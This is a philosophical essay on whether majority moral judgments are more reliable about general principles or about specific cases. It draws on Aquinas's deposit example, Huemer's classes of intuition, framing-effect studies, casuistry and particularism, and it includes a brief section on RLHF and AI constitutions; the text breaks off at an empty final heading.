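# Are majority moral judgments less reliable about specific cases than about general principles?

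## What it means for a moral judgment to be general, specific and reliable

Moral questions vary in how specific they are. A general principle is a judgment about a kind of act, such as that lying is wrong. Deciding whether a nurse should tell a dying man that his son is on the way, when the son is not coming, requires a case judgment, which is about one act in its circumstances. Most people accept that lying is wrong and that promises should be kept, but they often seem to disagree about cases like the nurse's. This impression motivates the gradient claim, which is that majority or conventional moral judgments become less reliable as the questions become more specific.

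People who accept the gradient claim think we know general principles better than we know what to do in a given case. Others think the reverse, that people judge described cases well but go wrong when they generalize from them. A third possible view is that neither level is more reliable as such, and that reliability depends on other features of the question, such as how familiar it is or how many considerations conflict.

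Three instructions make the difference in detail concrete. A person can accept or reject each of them.

1. Return what you were entrusted with.
2. Return a weapon to its owner.
3. Return this weapon to this owner, who is angry and has named a target.

The example appears in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates asks the elderly Cephalus whether justice is simply telling the truth and returning what one has received. Socrates then describes a friend who hands over his weapons while sane, goes mad and demands them back. Cephalus agrees at once that one should not return them. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, notes that returning a deposit was antiquity's typical example of just conduct because banks were rare. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas raised the same case in *Summa Theologiae*, with a madman's sword, as an objection to the view that one must always return a thing to the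 person one took it from. In an earlier article of that work, *Whether the natural law is the same in all men?*, he says more broadly that returning goods held in trust is right in most cases, but not when the owner wants them in order to fight against one's country.

Socrates presents the verdict on the mad friend as one that everyone would accept. So in the oldest version of the example, people agree about the detailed case, but the general rule fails if it is taken to have no exceptions.

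### Three senses of "specific"

The deposit rule and the case of the angry owner differ in several ways, and "specific" can refer to any of them. In the strict sense, a question is more specific the more circumstances it fixes. The deposit rule fixes almost none, while the case of the angry owner fixes the object, the person, his mood and his plan.

Precision is how exactly a claim defines what it covers. "Return every object to the person who handed it over, within a day of the request" is much more precise than "return what you were entrusted with", yet it applies to just as many kinds of object and owner. The case of the angry owner is detailed but still vague, because "angry" has no sharp boundary and the case doesn't specify whether giving the weapon back next week would count as returning it.

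Van der Steen and Musschenga (1992), in *The issue of generality in ethics*, distinguish generality from universality using two rules from the philosopher R. M. Hare. One is "Never kill people", and the other adds exceptions such as self-defence and judicial execution. Both rules are universal because they mention no particular person, time or place, but the short one is more general. If killing is wrong except under conditions C, one can either keep the short rule and let C override it when the occasion arises, or write C into the rule. The two policies are logically equivalent, but the short rule on its own sometimes gives the wrong answer, and adding C corrects this by making the rule less general. Because nobody can list every exception in advance, a rule that holds everywhere has to leave C partly vague. This complicates any comparison between judgments about principles and judgments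 about cases, because people who all endorse "killing is wrong" may have different exceptions in mind.

Aquinas seems to think that adding detail makes a rule less reliable. He remarks that the more conditions one adds to the rule about returning deposits, the more ways it can fail. But his conditions specify how to return the goods, such as with a certain guarantee or in a certain way. Each adds a requirement that could be wrong on a given occasion. An exception instead removes occasions on which the rule would have been wrong. So extra detail can make a rule more or less reliable, depending on whether it adds a requirement or an exception.

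Conflict between moral considerations is also distinct from specificity. "Return this umbrella to this owner, who is standing at your door in the rain" specifies about as many circumstances as the case of the angry owner, and nobody would hesitate over it. "May one break a promise to save a stranger's life at the cost of a friend's?" names nobody and specifies very little, but it is hard. The case of the angry owner is difficult because a claim of ownership conflicts with protecting a likely victim, and the number of facts adds little to the difficulty.

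Much of the experimental evidence comes from cases that are both specific and involve a moral conflict. Psychologists often study sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by sacrificing another. Rehren (2020) points out in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that these dilemmas are difficult by design. If people judge a runaway trolley case less reliably than the principle "lying is wrong", the cause may be the detail in the case or the conflict.

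### Agreement, stability and accuracy

"Reliable" also needs defining, since it could refer to agreement, stability or accuracy. Agreement is the share of people who give the same answer. If a researcher asks 100 people about the angry owner and 60 say that one should keep the weapon, agreement is 60%. Stability is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked again. If 85 of the 100 repeat their answers a week later, stability is 85%. Accuracy is how often the answers are correct, which neither percentage measures.

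If 60 of a hundred people give one answer to a question and 40 give the other, and only one answer is right, then at most 60% of them are right. Even if every vote were that close, the majority could be right every time, and the jury theorem, a mathematical result about pooled votes, gives conditions under which that is likely. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Aquinas repeats Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong in theft, and he takes this as a case of a whole people being mistaken. So a survey that found less agreement on more detailed questions would not establish that the majority is less reliable about them. It would show that the minimum share of individuals who must be wrong is higher for the detailed questions, but not how often the majority is right about either kind of question.

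Stable judgments, likewise, are not necessarily accurate. Someone who gives opposite answers to the same question a week apart was wrong once, but someone who gives the same answer twice may have been wrong both times. Rehren gave the same people six sacrificial dilemmas three times, at intervals of six to eight days. He compared the results with repeat data from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which ask for agreement with short moral statements. He expected answers to the dilemmas to be less stable, but on three measures the different kinds of judgment were about equally stable. This is only weak evidence against the idea that stability varies with specificity, because the dilemmas and questionnaire items also differ in wording and in how much conflict they involve, and the effects of these differences could cancel out.

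### What stands in for accuracy

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) starts from the difficulty that there is no broad consensus about which moral claims are true. We therefore cannot count errors in moral judgment the way we can count a weather forecaster's wrong predictions, but we can look for inconsistency. If someone believes both a claim and its denial, one of those beliefs is false, even if we don't know which.

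The plainest inconsistency is a contradiction between two judgments that a person holds at the same time. Someone who thinks that one must always return what one was entrusted with, and also that one must not return the weapon to its angry owner, is wrong about at least one of them. But finding the contradiction doesn't show which judgment is mistaken, so this method can't settle the gradient claim, which is about whether general or specific judgments deserve less trust. The contradiction may also be only apparent. If the person meant that one should return deposits unless there is a serious reason not to, the two judgments are consistent and the principle was only stated imprecisely.

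A second kind of evidence comes from changing something irrelevant, such as the wording or order of the questions, and seeing whether the answers change. If they do, this is called a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton discusses an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron in which a man selling a car lies about a defect. Participants rated the lie in three versions, with the buyer as a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger. When the friend came first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that a randomly chosen participant would have answered differently in the other order.

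Suppose there is one right answer about whether lying to a friend is worse. If it is worse, 12% of the participants were wrong in one order and 34% in the other, an average of 23%. If it is not, 88% and 66% were wrong, an average of 77%. The average error rate was therefore at least 23%, but the experiment can't establish whether it was 23% or 77%.

The 22% is a net difference, because different people saw the two orders. If some participants would have switched against the trend, more than 22% would have switched in total. For this sort of reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers cannot accurately estimate the extent of framing effects by comparing separate groups alone, so they tested the same people under both framings. The way of asking can matter as well as the wording. Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*,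 report six studies in which which of two acts people judged more moral could change with the task they used to express the judgment.

The survey *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* acknowledges that calling a change irrelevant is also a moral claim. This hardly matters for question order, which almost every moral theory treats as irrelevant, but it would matter a good deal if the researcher varied whether the angry owner was a friend. The same survey finds that order affects judgments about marginal scenarios but not about some others. No one comes to approve of murder for fun because of the preceding story, for example. If a researcher tested principles with clear examples and case judgments with marginal ones, the principles would appear more reliable, but the choice of examples would have produced that difference.

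The remaining substitute for accuracy is reversal on reflection. A person thinks longer, learns a fact or hears an argument, and gives up the earlier judgment, as Cephalus does when he hears about the mad friend. Unlike an order effect, his reversal shows which judgment he thinks is better. He could still be wrong about that, since people also give up good judgments because of bad arguments. A little later in the dialogue, Socrates leads Cephalus's son Polemarchus to the conclusion that the just man is a kind of thief, and Polemarchus replies that he no longer knows what he meant. Shorey's note describes the fallacy in that argument as intentional.

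Not every change of mind comes from reflection. Rehren reasoned that if people changed their answers for reasons, they would mostly stick to the new answers, and open-minded people would change more often. He tested both predictions and concluded that reasons could not easily explain the changes he observed. Much of the week-to-week change seems closer to noise, meaning error that varies from day to day or person to person and has no consistent direction.

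### Majority and conventional judgments

The gradient claim mentions majority and conventional judgments together, but they are different. A majority judgment is the answer that more than half of some group gives, while a conventional judgment is the verdict that follows from a society's accepted morality. In the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart lists the conventional morality of social groups and enlightened moral criticism as separate influences on the law, and the critics he has in mind may be few or many.

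In a small and homogeneous society, the society's moral code and the judgments of most of its members will rarely differ. In larger societies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, people often belong to groups whose codes conflict with the society's own, and they do not always accept the society's code. A society could teach its children that deposits must always be returned, while most of its adults would tell a pollster that the person holding the weapon should keep it.

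Majority judgments and conventional judgments also differ as cases become more detailed. A pollster can collect a majority judgment on any question, however peculiar. A society's accepted code consists largely of rules about kinds of act, so someone has to interpret it to reach a verdict on the angry owner, and two people who are equally loyal to it may interpret it differently. Surveys are therefore primarily evidence about majority judgments, and are evidence about conventional judgments only to the extent that people answer by their society's code.

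### What "correct" can mean

Accuracy presupposes that some moral judgments are correct. Moral realists can easily accept this. Eklund and Michaelson summarize realism as the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's mind or stance, and that these truths determine whether a judgment is true. A realist can therefore ask whether moral judgments become less accurate as they become more specific, much as one asks whether eyesight gets worse with distance.

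Expressivists deny that moral claims describe such facts. They think that saying lying is wrong expresses an attitude or a prescription. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* explains that they can still call moral beliefs justified and even "true" by adopting a deflationary conception of truth, on which calling "lying is wrong" true adds nothing to saying that lying is wrong. An expressivist can call a judgment mistaken if she would withdraw it after getting the facts straight, removing her contradictions and thinking for longer. For her, the question is whether judgments about cases need withdrawing more often than principles do. She and the realist can both use contradictions and reversals as evidence, but the realist treats them as signs that a judgment has missed the truth, while she treats them as closer to what makes it mistaken.

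The question changes more for a relativist who takes each society's actual morality as the only standard. On that view, the accepted code cannot be wrong for the society that accepts it, but its members can still misapply it. The gradient claim about conventional judgments then means only that members misapply the code more often in detailed cases.

### Value learning, RLHF and constitutions

The gradient claim matters in practice because AI developers collect moral judgments at both levels. In value learning, an AI system infers from human judgments how it should behave. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers use this approach because nobody can write down everything that desirable behavior involves, but people are much better at recognizing acceptable behavior than at defining it. That premise gives some reason to trust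 judgments about specific cases.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgments of specific outputs. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a single score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The standard method treats disagreement among raters as noise around one shared answer.

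A constitution here is a written list of general principles that developers use to train or steer a model. Its principles are about as general as the deposit rule, whereas RLHF relies on judgments about cases nearly as specific as the angry owner's. Halpern and colleagues note that making the list still requires aggregating people's preferences over principles, and that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict.

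## The case that general judgments are more reliable

Aquinas was an early defender of the view that moral judgments become less reliable as they become more specific. He thought that everyone knows the most general principles of morality but that people often go wrong about details. In *Whether the natural law is the same in all men?* he writes that "the more we descend to matters of detail, the more frequently we encounter defects".

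### Aquinas on principles and details

Aquinas explains this by comparing ethics with geometry. Geometry deals with things that cannot be otherwise, so a theorem about the angles of a triangle holds without exception, as the axioms do, even though many people don't know the theorem. Ethics deals with actions, whose circumstances vary, so a rule that follows from the general principles can be right in most circumstances and wrong in others. The deposit rule, for example, follows from the principle that one should act according to reason, but returning goods to someone who will use them against one's country would be harmful and therefore unreasonable.

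Conclusions about details can therefore fail because the rule has an exception, or because the rule holds but passion or bad habits have corrupted people's reason so that they don't know it, as Aquinas thinks happened with the Germans and theft. Later in *The Natural Law*, the same part of the *Summa*, he adds that bad arguments and depraved customs can erase such rules from people's minds, and that passion can stop someone from applying a principle to a particular act. But he thinks nothing can entirely erase the most general principles.

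Exceptions to rules are poor evidence that general moral judgments are more reliable than specific ones. Aquinas can say that the rule of returning deposits fails when a traitor asks for his back only because he trusts his judgment about that case, which corrects the more general judgment. Only the corruption of reason by passion or custom could be evidence that people's judgments about specific cases are unreliable.

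Aquinas's first principles are also very general. The first is that one should do and pursue good and avoid evil. Others have a little more content, such as that one should avoid ignorance and not offend the people one lives with. He treats the deposit rule as a conclusion from such principles, and "lying is wrong" and "keep your promises" seem about as general as that rule. So his confidence in the first principles doesn't extend to the principles people usually have in mind when they make the gradient claim. The very first principle may also be safe because it has so little content. Two people who disagree about returning the weapon can both accept it. Henry Sidgwick later made a similar complaint about the vagueness of common moral rules.

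The example of the Germans is weaker than Aquinas suggests. Caesar, in the *Gallic War*, reports only that the Germans saw no disgrace in robbery committed outside their own state's borders. They defended it as a way to train the young and prevent laziness, and they thought it impious to harm a guest. If Caesar was right, the Germans had rules about how to treat people and their property, but the rules protected too few people. That mistake was about a kind of act, so it would have led them to misjudge every raid, however well they understood the details.

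### How errors build up over several steps

Aquinas's remark that a rule with more conditions has more ways to fail suggests a simple calculation. Suppose someone decides to keep the angry owner's weapon by reasoning as follows.

1. One should return deposits unless there is a serious reason not to.
2. Preventing a killing is a serious reason.
3. The owner means his threat.
4. He would use this weapon to carry it out.
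5. No milder measure, such as warning the target, would work as well.

If each step is right 95% of the time and errors at different steps are independent, then all five steps are right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The chain is therefore much less reliable than the general principle in step 1, which is right 95% of the time. With fourteen steps, the chance that all of them are right falls below one half.

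Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses the same formula for a different purpose. If we are 95% confident about each of fifteen social practices that it is not a moral catastrophe, and the questions are independent, we should be only about 46% confident that none of the practices is. He adds that we are more likely to be making at least one mistake because some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

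The same holds for the steps of an argument. The chance that every step is right depends on how the mistakes are related:

| Steps, each right 95% of the time | Mistakes never occur together | Mistakes are independent | Mistakes always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 15 | 25% | 46% | 95% |

If errors in the five steps are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is close to the lowest it could be. But someone who is frightened of the owner may overestimate both his sincerity and his readiness to use the weapon, so errors in steps 3 and 4 tend to occur together. The chance that all five steps are right is then higher than 77%, though never above 95%.

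The worst case follows from a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) attributes to Patrick Suppes. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, where a claim's uncertainty is one minus its probability. If five premises each have an uncertainty of 5%, the conclusion is therefore at least 75% probable, whether or not errors in the premises are independent.

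But the theorem only limits how uncertain the conclusion can be. It doesn't imply that the conclusion is less certain than the premises, because a verdict can be right even when a step towards it is wrong. For example, the owner may be bluffing about his target and still be about to hurt himself. If half of the verdicts that rest on a mistake turn out right, five independent steps give the right verdict about 89% of the time, which is the 77% of cases with no mistake plus half of the other 23%.

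Backup reasons also lower the limit on a verdict's uncertainty. Suppose the premises are that one should keep a weapon from anyone who would hurt someone with it, that this owner would attack his target, and that he would hurt himself. The verdict follows from the principle and either prediction, so a refinement of the theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ernest Adams and Howard Levine, gives each prediction half weight. If each premise has an uncertainty of 5%, the limit on the verdict's uncertainty falls from 15% to 10%.

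Many of the steps in such an argument are also factual. A person holding the weapon has to guess whether the owner means his threat, but a description of the case can state that he does, that he would use this weapon and that nothing milder would work. Only steps 1 and 2 are then in doubt, and both are right about 90% of the time. So the calculation is a better reason to distrust people's decisions in real situations than their answers about described cases.

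### Whether people deduce verdicts from principles

The calculation also assumes that people reason from a principle to the case. Even when they do, the principle can be more reliable than the verdict only if it allows exceptions. "Always return deposits" implies that one should return this deposit, so by the same theorem it cannot be more probable than that verdict. Aquinas's deposit rule does allow exceptions, since he says that it holds in most cases. A verdict based on his rule therefore needs the further premise that this case isn't an exception, and that premise could be false even if the rule is true.

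Defenders of general rules can still make a practical argument from this. Suppose owners should get their deposits back 98% of the time. Someone who always returns deposits is right 98% of the time, while someone who works through five steps each time may do worse. The argument is good for ordinary deposits but much weaker for the cases that make people stop and think. When angry owners ask for their weapons back, the exceptions may outnumber the cases in which the rule holds.

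Aquinas does describe a kind of deduction in *Of Each Quasi-integral Part Of Prudence*, another part of the *Summa*, in which a conclusion about a single act follows from one universal premise and one particular premise. But someone has to choose the premises, and that requires assessing the circumstances first. *Treatise on Prudence*, a commentary on Aquinas, says that prudent people differ from others in judging which premises are appropriate to act on. *The Revival of Prudence* argues that rules alone are not enough to make that choice, because one would need another rule to say when each rule applies, and so on without end.

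Aquinas thinks that people learn to judge particular cases from experience. In an article on prudence (online at CCEL), he concedes that human reason cannot grasp the infinite number of particular cases. But he says experience reduces them to a finite number that usually occur, and knowing these is enough for human prudence. He adds that memory and experience train an inner sense that judges particular cases promptly. For example, a nurse who has sat with many dying patients may know what to say without reasoning step by step.

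If people judge cases in this way, we can't calculate the reliability of their verdicts by multiplying the reliability of steps they never took. We would have to find out how often the verdicts are right, which will depend on who is judging. Aquinas advises people to learn from their elders and the more experienced in such matters. His view therefore allows that the majority may judge cases badly while a few judge them well, which supports the gradient claim about majorities but not about everyone.

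If people instead arrive at their principles by generalizing from cases, their errors about cases carry over into the principles, and the principle is the less reliable judgment. A strict principle that covers five different kinds of case is true only if it gives the right answer in all five. By the same arithmetic as before, someone who is right about each kind 95% of the time, independently, has a 77% chance of being right about all five.

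### Huemer's classes of intuition

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, defends some general judgments without assuming that people deduce their verdicts. He says that someone has an intuition when a claim seems true to them as they think about it, before any reasoning. He is a moral realist and thinks that all justified moral beliefs ultimately rest on intuitions, but he takes seriously the evidence that many intuitions come from bias. He proposes keeping the intuitions least likely to come from bias, even if this means giving up much of common-sense morality.

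Evidence that an intuition is biased gives us a reason to stop relying on it, but no reason to believe the opposite. If someone learns that evolution produced her sense that incest is wrong, she has not learned that incest is permissible. So discounting a biased intuition leaves the moral question open unless other intuitions can settle it.

Huemer sorts intuitions mainly by how general they are:

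| Class | An example from Huemer | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | One must rescue the child drowning in a shallow pond | Emotion, evolution, culture |
| Mid-level | Other things being equal, one ought to keep one's promises | Emotion, evolution, culture and overgeneralization |
| Abstract theoretical | The right action is always the one with the best overall consequences | Overgeneralization |
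| Formal, a special kind of abstract intuition | If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third | None of these, in his view |

He gives a separate reason why each source of error affects specific judgments more. People react more strongly to the claim that killing deformed infants is acceptable than to the claim that a being has a right to something only if it can desire it. Evolution would have favored attitudes to specific behavior, such as incest or the care of children, because our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. A culture has clear rules about whom people may marry or how to greet a stranger, but it is unclear whether it accepts any particular theory of rights.

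Overgeneralization is the habit of testing a general claim against typical cases and overlooking the rest. Huemer gives a nonmoral example, the claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This seems true until we consider two assassins who fire at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but he would have died without it. People give up the general claim once they hear this story, so the claim's appeal must have depended on the cases they had in mind.

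Mid-level intuitions are specific enough for emotion and culture to distort them and general enough for people to overlook exceptions. Huemer says they seem to give us "the worst of both worlds". Adding a qualification, as in "adultery is wrong in typical cases", makes them less likely to be false, but then they don't settle the untypical cases.

So Huemer suggests that reliability is, if anything, lowest at the middle level of generality, and he doesn't think it falls steadily as questions become more specific. "Lying is wrong" and "promises should be kept" are at that middle level, so his argument gives no reason to trust them more than judgments about cases. He also says that we have to consider an intuition's content as well as its generality, and that we should be suspicious of intuitions that favor ourselves or our own society.

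Huemer places special trust in formal intuitions, which constrain moral theories without judging anything good or bad. He illustrates their use with two actions that affect two people, here called Ann and Ben. One action lowers Ann's well-being by 1 unit and raises Ben's by 2, and the other lowers Ben's by 1 and raises Ann's by 2. Many people think it is wrong to harm someone in certain ways even for a slightly greater benefit to someone else. On this view, if both harms are of that sort, each action is wrong. A plausible formal principle says that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. Yet doing both leaves Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off. Huemer thinks conflicts like this might justify giving up the common view about harm, but he grants that its defenders could reject the formal principle instead.

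They would have some grounds for doing so. Suppose either of two drugs would harm a patient if taken alone, but together they would cure him. It is wrong to give him only one, but right to give him both. Huemer also states a more careful version of the principle, which requires that the second action be wrong given that one does the first. The drugs are not a counterexample to that version. But someone who accepted the simpler version may have been thinking only of actions that don't affect each other. That would be an overgeneralization, and Huemer thinks formal intuitions are largely free of those.

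His evidence for that freedom is that people react differently to counterexamples. They drop the claim about causes when they hear about the assassins, but when Stuart Rachels offered a counterexample to the principle about "better than", many people called it a paradox. In Rachels's example, each period of pleasure seems better than the one before, being slightly less intense but twice as long. Yet the final period, millions of years of barely noticeable pleasure, seems no better than the first, a year of ecstasy. Calling this a paradox shows that people hold the principle firmly, but not that the principle is true.

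The rest of Huemer's case has a similar limit, because he argues from where emotion, evolution and culture would be expected to interfere and doesn't measure how often each class of intuition is wrong. Experiments that ask people the same question in abstract and concrete form test more directly whether concrete details distort their answers. Huemer also accepts that formal intuitions, even if very reliable, cannot produce a moral system by themselves, so someone who wants to know whether lying is wrong has to rely on intuitions that Huemer trusts less.

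### Past moral error

Many people in history seem to have accepted good principles but judged particular practices badly. Williams doubts that any society other than ours has avoided oppressive discrimination, needless wars and the routine use of torture. He suspects that many of the people responsible sincerely believed in what they were doing, although he notes that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression. The Romans, for instance, considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. He concludes that our society probably has serious moral blind spots too.

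If Williams is right, conventional judgments about practices have often been wrong. The gradient claim also requires evidence that the same societies were right about general principles. *Justinian's Institutes*, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law, provides some. Its basic precepts are to live honestly, to injure no one and to give everyone their due. It also states that by the law of nature all people were originally free, and that slavery is contrary to nature. A few paragraphs later it divides people into free men and slaves and explains how someone becomes a slave.

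Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, defends a general account that fits this example. She argues that moral progress consists in understanding existing moral concepts more deeply, and that new insights could not spread if they required wholly new concepts. In her view, people in past societies already had the moral ideas they needed, and their societies failed because they refused to examine their practices critically.

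However, *Justinian's Institutes* acknowledges the conflict and accepts slavery anyway, so it is not clear evidence of a mistake about how a principle applies. Aquinas removes the conflict by weakening the principle. In *The Natural Law* he says that equal liberty belongs to natural law only in the sense that nature did not introduce its opposite, much as nature did not give us clothes, and that human reason then added servitude because it was useful. Someone who reasons like this accepts slavery because of a general view about liberty, not because he has misjudged a detail.

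The strongest reply to the historical argument is that societies with unjust practices also held false general principles. In his *Cornerstone Address* of March 1861, Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy (the slaveholding states that had left the United States), told his audience that their government rested on the "great truth" that Black people were not equal to white people and that slavery was their natural condition. He said of slavery's opponents, "Their conclusions are right if their premises are", but he rejected their premise that the races were equal. His own conclusion about slavery followed from a false belief about natural hierarchy that was at least as general as "injure no one".

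The speech also contains an example on the other side. According to Stephens, Thomas Jefferson and most of the leading statesmen of his time believed that enslaving Africans violated the laws of nature and was wrong in principle. Yet the constitution of that period protected slavery for as long as slavery lasted. Stephens wanted to present his own government as the first founded on the opposite belief, so he is not a neutral witness to their views. If he was right about them, they condemned slavery in general and still accepted it in practice. They may have misjudged the practice, or they may have failed to act on a judgment they knew was correct.

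Principles and practices may also be too closely connected for us to say which was at fault. *The dynamics of moral progress*, a reply to Moody-Adams, argues that beliefs and institutions change together, mainly because social, economic and epistemic conditions change. On this account, a society's view of who counts as an equal changes along with its economy and laws. The society does not settle its principles first and then slowly discover what they imply about slavery.

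Factual mistakes complicate the matter further. Williams compares two people who want to exterminate the Jews. One believes genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and the other believes all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilization. Williams considers them about equally guilty, but only the first has to hold a false moral principle. The second could accept an ordinary principle of self-defense and be wrong only about the facts. Stephens's belief in natural hierarchy mixes both kinds of error, since it includes claims about what people are like and how others may treat them.

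Our choice of examples also favors general principles. We remember "injure no one" as the principle of an unjust society because we still accept it, and we remember slavery as its practice because we have rejected it. Pairing the principles we have kept with the practices we have abandoned will make past societies look right about general principles and wrong about specific cases. A fairer comparison would start from everything a society believed at each level, including its general beliefs about who was born to rule and who to obey.

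## The case that judgments about particular cases are more reliable

An influential argument for trusting case judgments grew out of the work of the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Congress set up the commission in the 1970s, largely in response to well-publicized abuses of research subjects. Its eleven members had to recommend when researchers may experiment on people, including young children and prisoners. Five were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians.

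### Agreement on the National Commission

Stephen Toulmin (1982), a philosopher who worked on the commission's staff, recalls in *Equity and Principles* that the commissioners almost always came close to agreement, even on detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Many onlookers had expected them to disagree, and one had joked that they would decide "matters of eternal principle" by six votes to five.

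One of Toulmin's hard questions is whether researchers may inject a few five-year-olds with an experimental vaccine that could protect many other children. He recommends starting from simple situations where everyone can recognize harm or unfairness, and working towards the vaccine question one step at a time. In the Tuskegee study, government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He said in a 2004 interview with HHS, the US health department, that this study had given the commissioners an undoubtedly wicked example to compare with harder issues.

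When the commissioners explained why they agreed, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concludes that they were surer of their shared recommendations than of the principles that supposedly justified them. He came to suspect that the principles only reconciled the recommendations with each commissioner's other beliefs, and gave the recommendations no support.

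A recommendation can be more probable than any theory that supports it. Suppose it follows from each of three moral theories, which have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%. If the theories are incompatible, the chance that one of them is true is 90%, so the recommendation is at least 90% probable, although no theory is more than 40% probable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has described a similar pattern among judges who agree on outcomes without agreeing on theories.

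But the calculation requires that the recommendation follow from each theory. If Toulmin's suspicion is right, the commissioners reached their verdict before finding principles to fit it. Their different principles would then add little support, and the argument would depend on how well they had judged the cases.

### Reasoning from paradigm cases

Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, developed a theory from this experience in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry, the practice of resolving moral questions by comparing cases, has had a bad reputation since the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of making excuses for rich and high-born penitents.

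Casuists start from paradigm cases, which are clear examples of right or wrong conduct. *Casuistry as bioethical method* (Braunack-Mayer, 2001) quotes Jonsen's definition of a paradigm case as one in which the circumstances are clear, the relevant maxim is unambiguous and the rebuttals are weak "in the minds of almost any observer". Jonsen and Toulmin think even a small child can recognize typical cases of cruelty or truth-telling at a glance.

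To judge a harder case, a casuist first sets out who did what, when, where and how. She then looks for a maxim, a principle narrowed to fit the case, such as "people have a right to take their own risks". Finally, she places the case in a series of similar ones. In *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics*, Jonsen calls this step taxonomy and says that the case's similarities to and differences from a paradigm determine the verdict. Toulmin compares the method with the growth of the common law, in which judges extended liability for harm first to negligence and later to some harms that were nobody's fault.

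Jonsen and Toulmin say that maxims "hold good with certainty only in the typical conditions". Someone who knows that one should return borrowed things knows what to do with a borrowed umbrella on a rainy day, but the maxim becomes a worse guide as the circumstances get stranger. Confidence in case judgments also falls as the cases get further from a paradigm. So their theory predicts that reliability declines from clear cases to unclear ones, not from general questions to specific ones.

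The three instructions about deposits illustrate the difference. "Return what you were entrusted with" seems right because people think of typical deposits. "Return a weapon to its owner" is harder to accept or reject because it covers both a hunter collecting his rifle and a man planning a murder. The case of the angry owner who has named a target is the most detailed, but it closely resembles the case of Socrates' mad friend, which Cephalus judged without hesitation. A casuist would therefore expect people to be less confident about the second instruction than about the third.

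Cases described in about the same detail can also lie at different distances from a paradigm:

| Who wants the weapon back | Clear case it resembles | Main difference | Confidence a casuist would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calm owner who is going hunting | Returning an umbrella | The object is dangerous | High that one should return it |
| An angry owner who has named a target | Socrates' mad friend | The owner is sane | High that one should keep it |
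| An owner who made a threat last week and has since apologized | Both | He may still mean the threat | Low |
| An angry owner who says that his target is coming to kill him | Both | He may need the weapon to defend himself | Low |

If unusual cases also take longer to describe, added detail may seem to make people's judgments worse when the real cause is that the cases are less like paradigm cases.

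But a paradigm can itself be mistaken. Many slaveholders would have thought that returning a runaway slave to his owner was a clear case of returning property. Almost everyone in a society may find a case clear because they share the same bias. Casuists can answer that we should compare a case with several paradigms. Returning a runaway also resembles handing a kidnapped man back to his kidnappers, and someone who saw this might change her mind. But she would still have to judge which resemblance mattered more, and she couldn't settle that from the paradigms alone. John Arras argues in *Getting Down to Cases* that casuists also have trouble working out which cases are morally significant in the first place.

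### Dancy's particularism

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further than Jonsen and Toulmin, who keep maxims for typical conditions. He defends particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. He starts from the claim that a feature that counts in favor of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to her. In one of Dancy's examples, the borrower learns that the lender stole the book from a library. He then has no reason to return it to her, not even one that the library's claim outweighs. The pleasure people get from an act usually counts in its favor, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse.

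If other facts can always change how a feature counts morally, then a principle that gives the feature a fixed role will sometimes be wrong. Yet people seem to judge many cases correctly. Particularists infer that people make these judgments by responding directly to how the features of each case combine, without relying on an exceptionless principle.

Defenders of principles can resist the inference by stating the principle more carefully. The borrower of the stolen book has no reason to return it to the lender because the lender never owned it, so the example doesn't refute "return things to the people entitled to them". Particularists then have to find a case in which entitlement counts for nothing. The case of the angry owner might be one, since it is odd to think that his ownership gives any reason to hand him the weapon. But his ownership may give a reason that the danger to his target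 outweighs. People can agree that one should keep the weapon and still disagree about this, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether particularism is true.

Dancy's argument is about whether principles without exceptions are true, and it assumes that people often judge cases well. It might even be a reason for caution about judgments of cases, because if any further fact could reverse the force of a reason, someone who overlooks one fact may get the verdict badly wrong. Comparing a case with paradigms also becomes riskier, because a shared feature could count in favor of an act in one case and against it in the other.

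### What the commissioners agreed about

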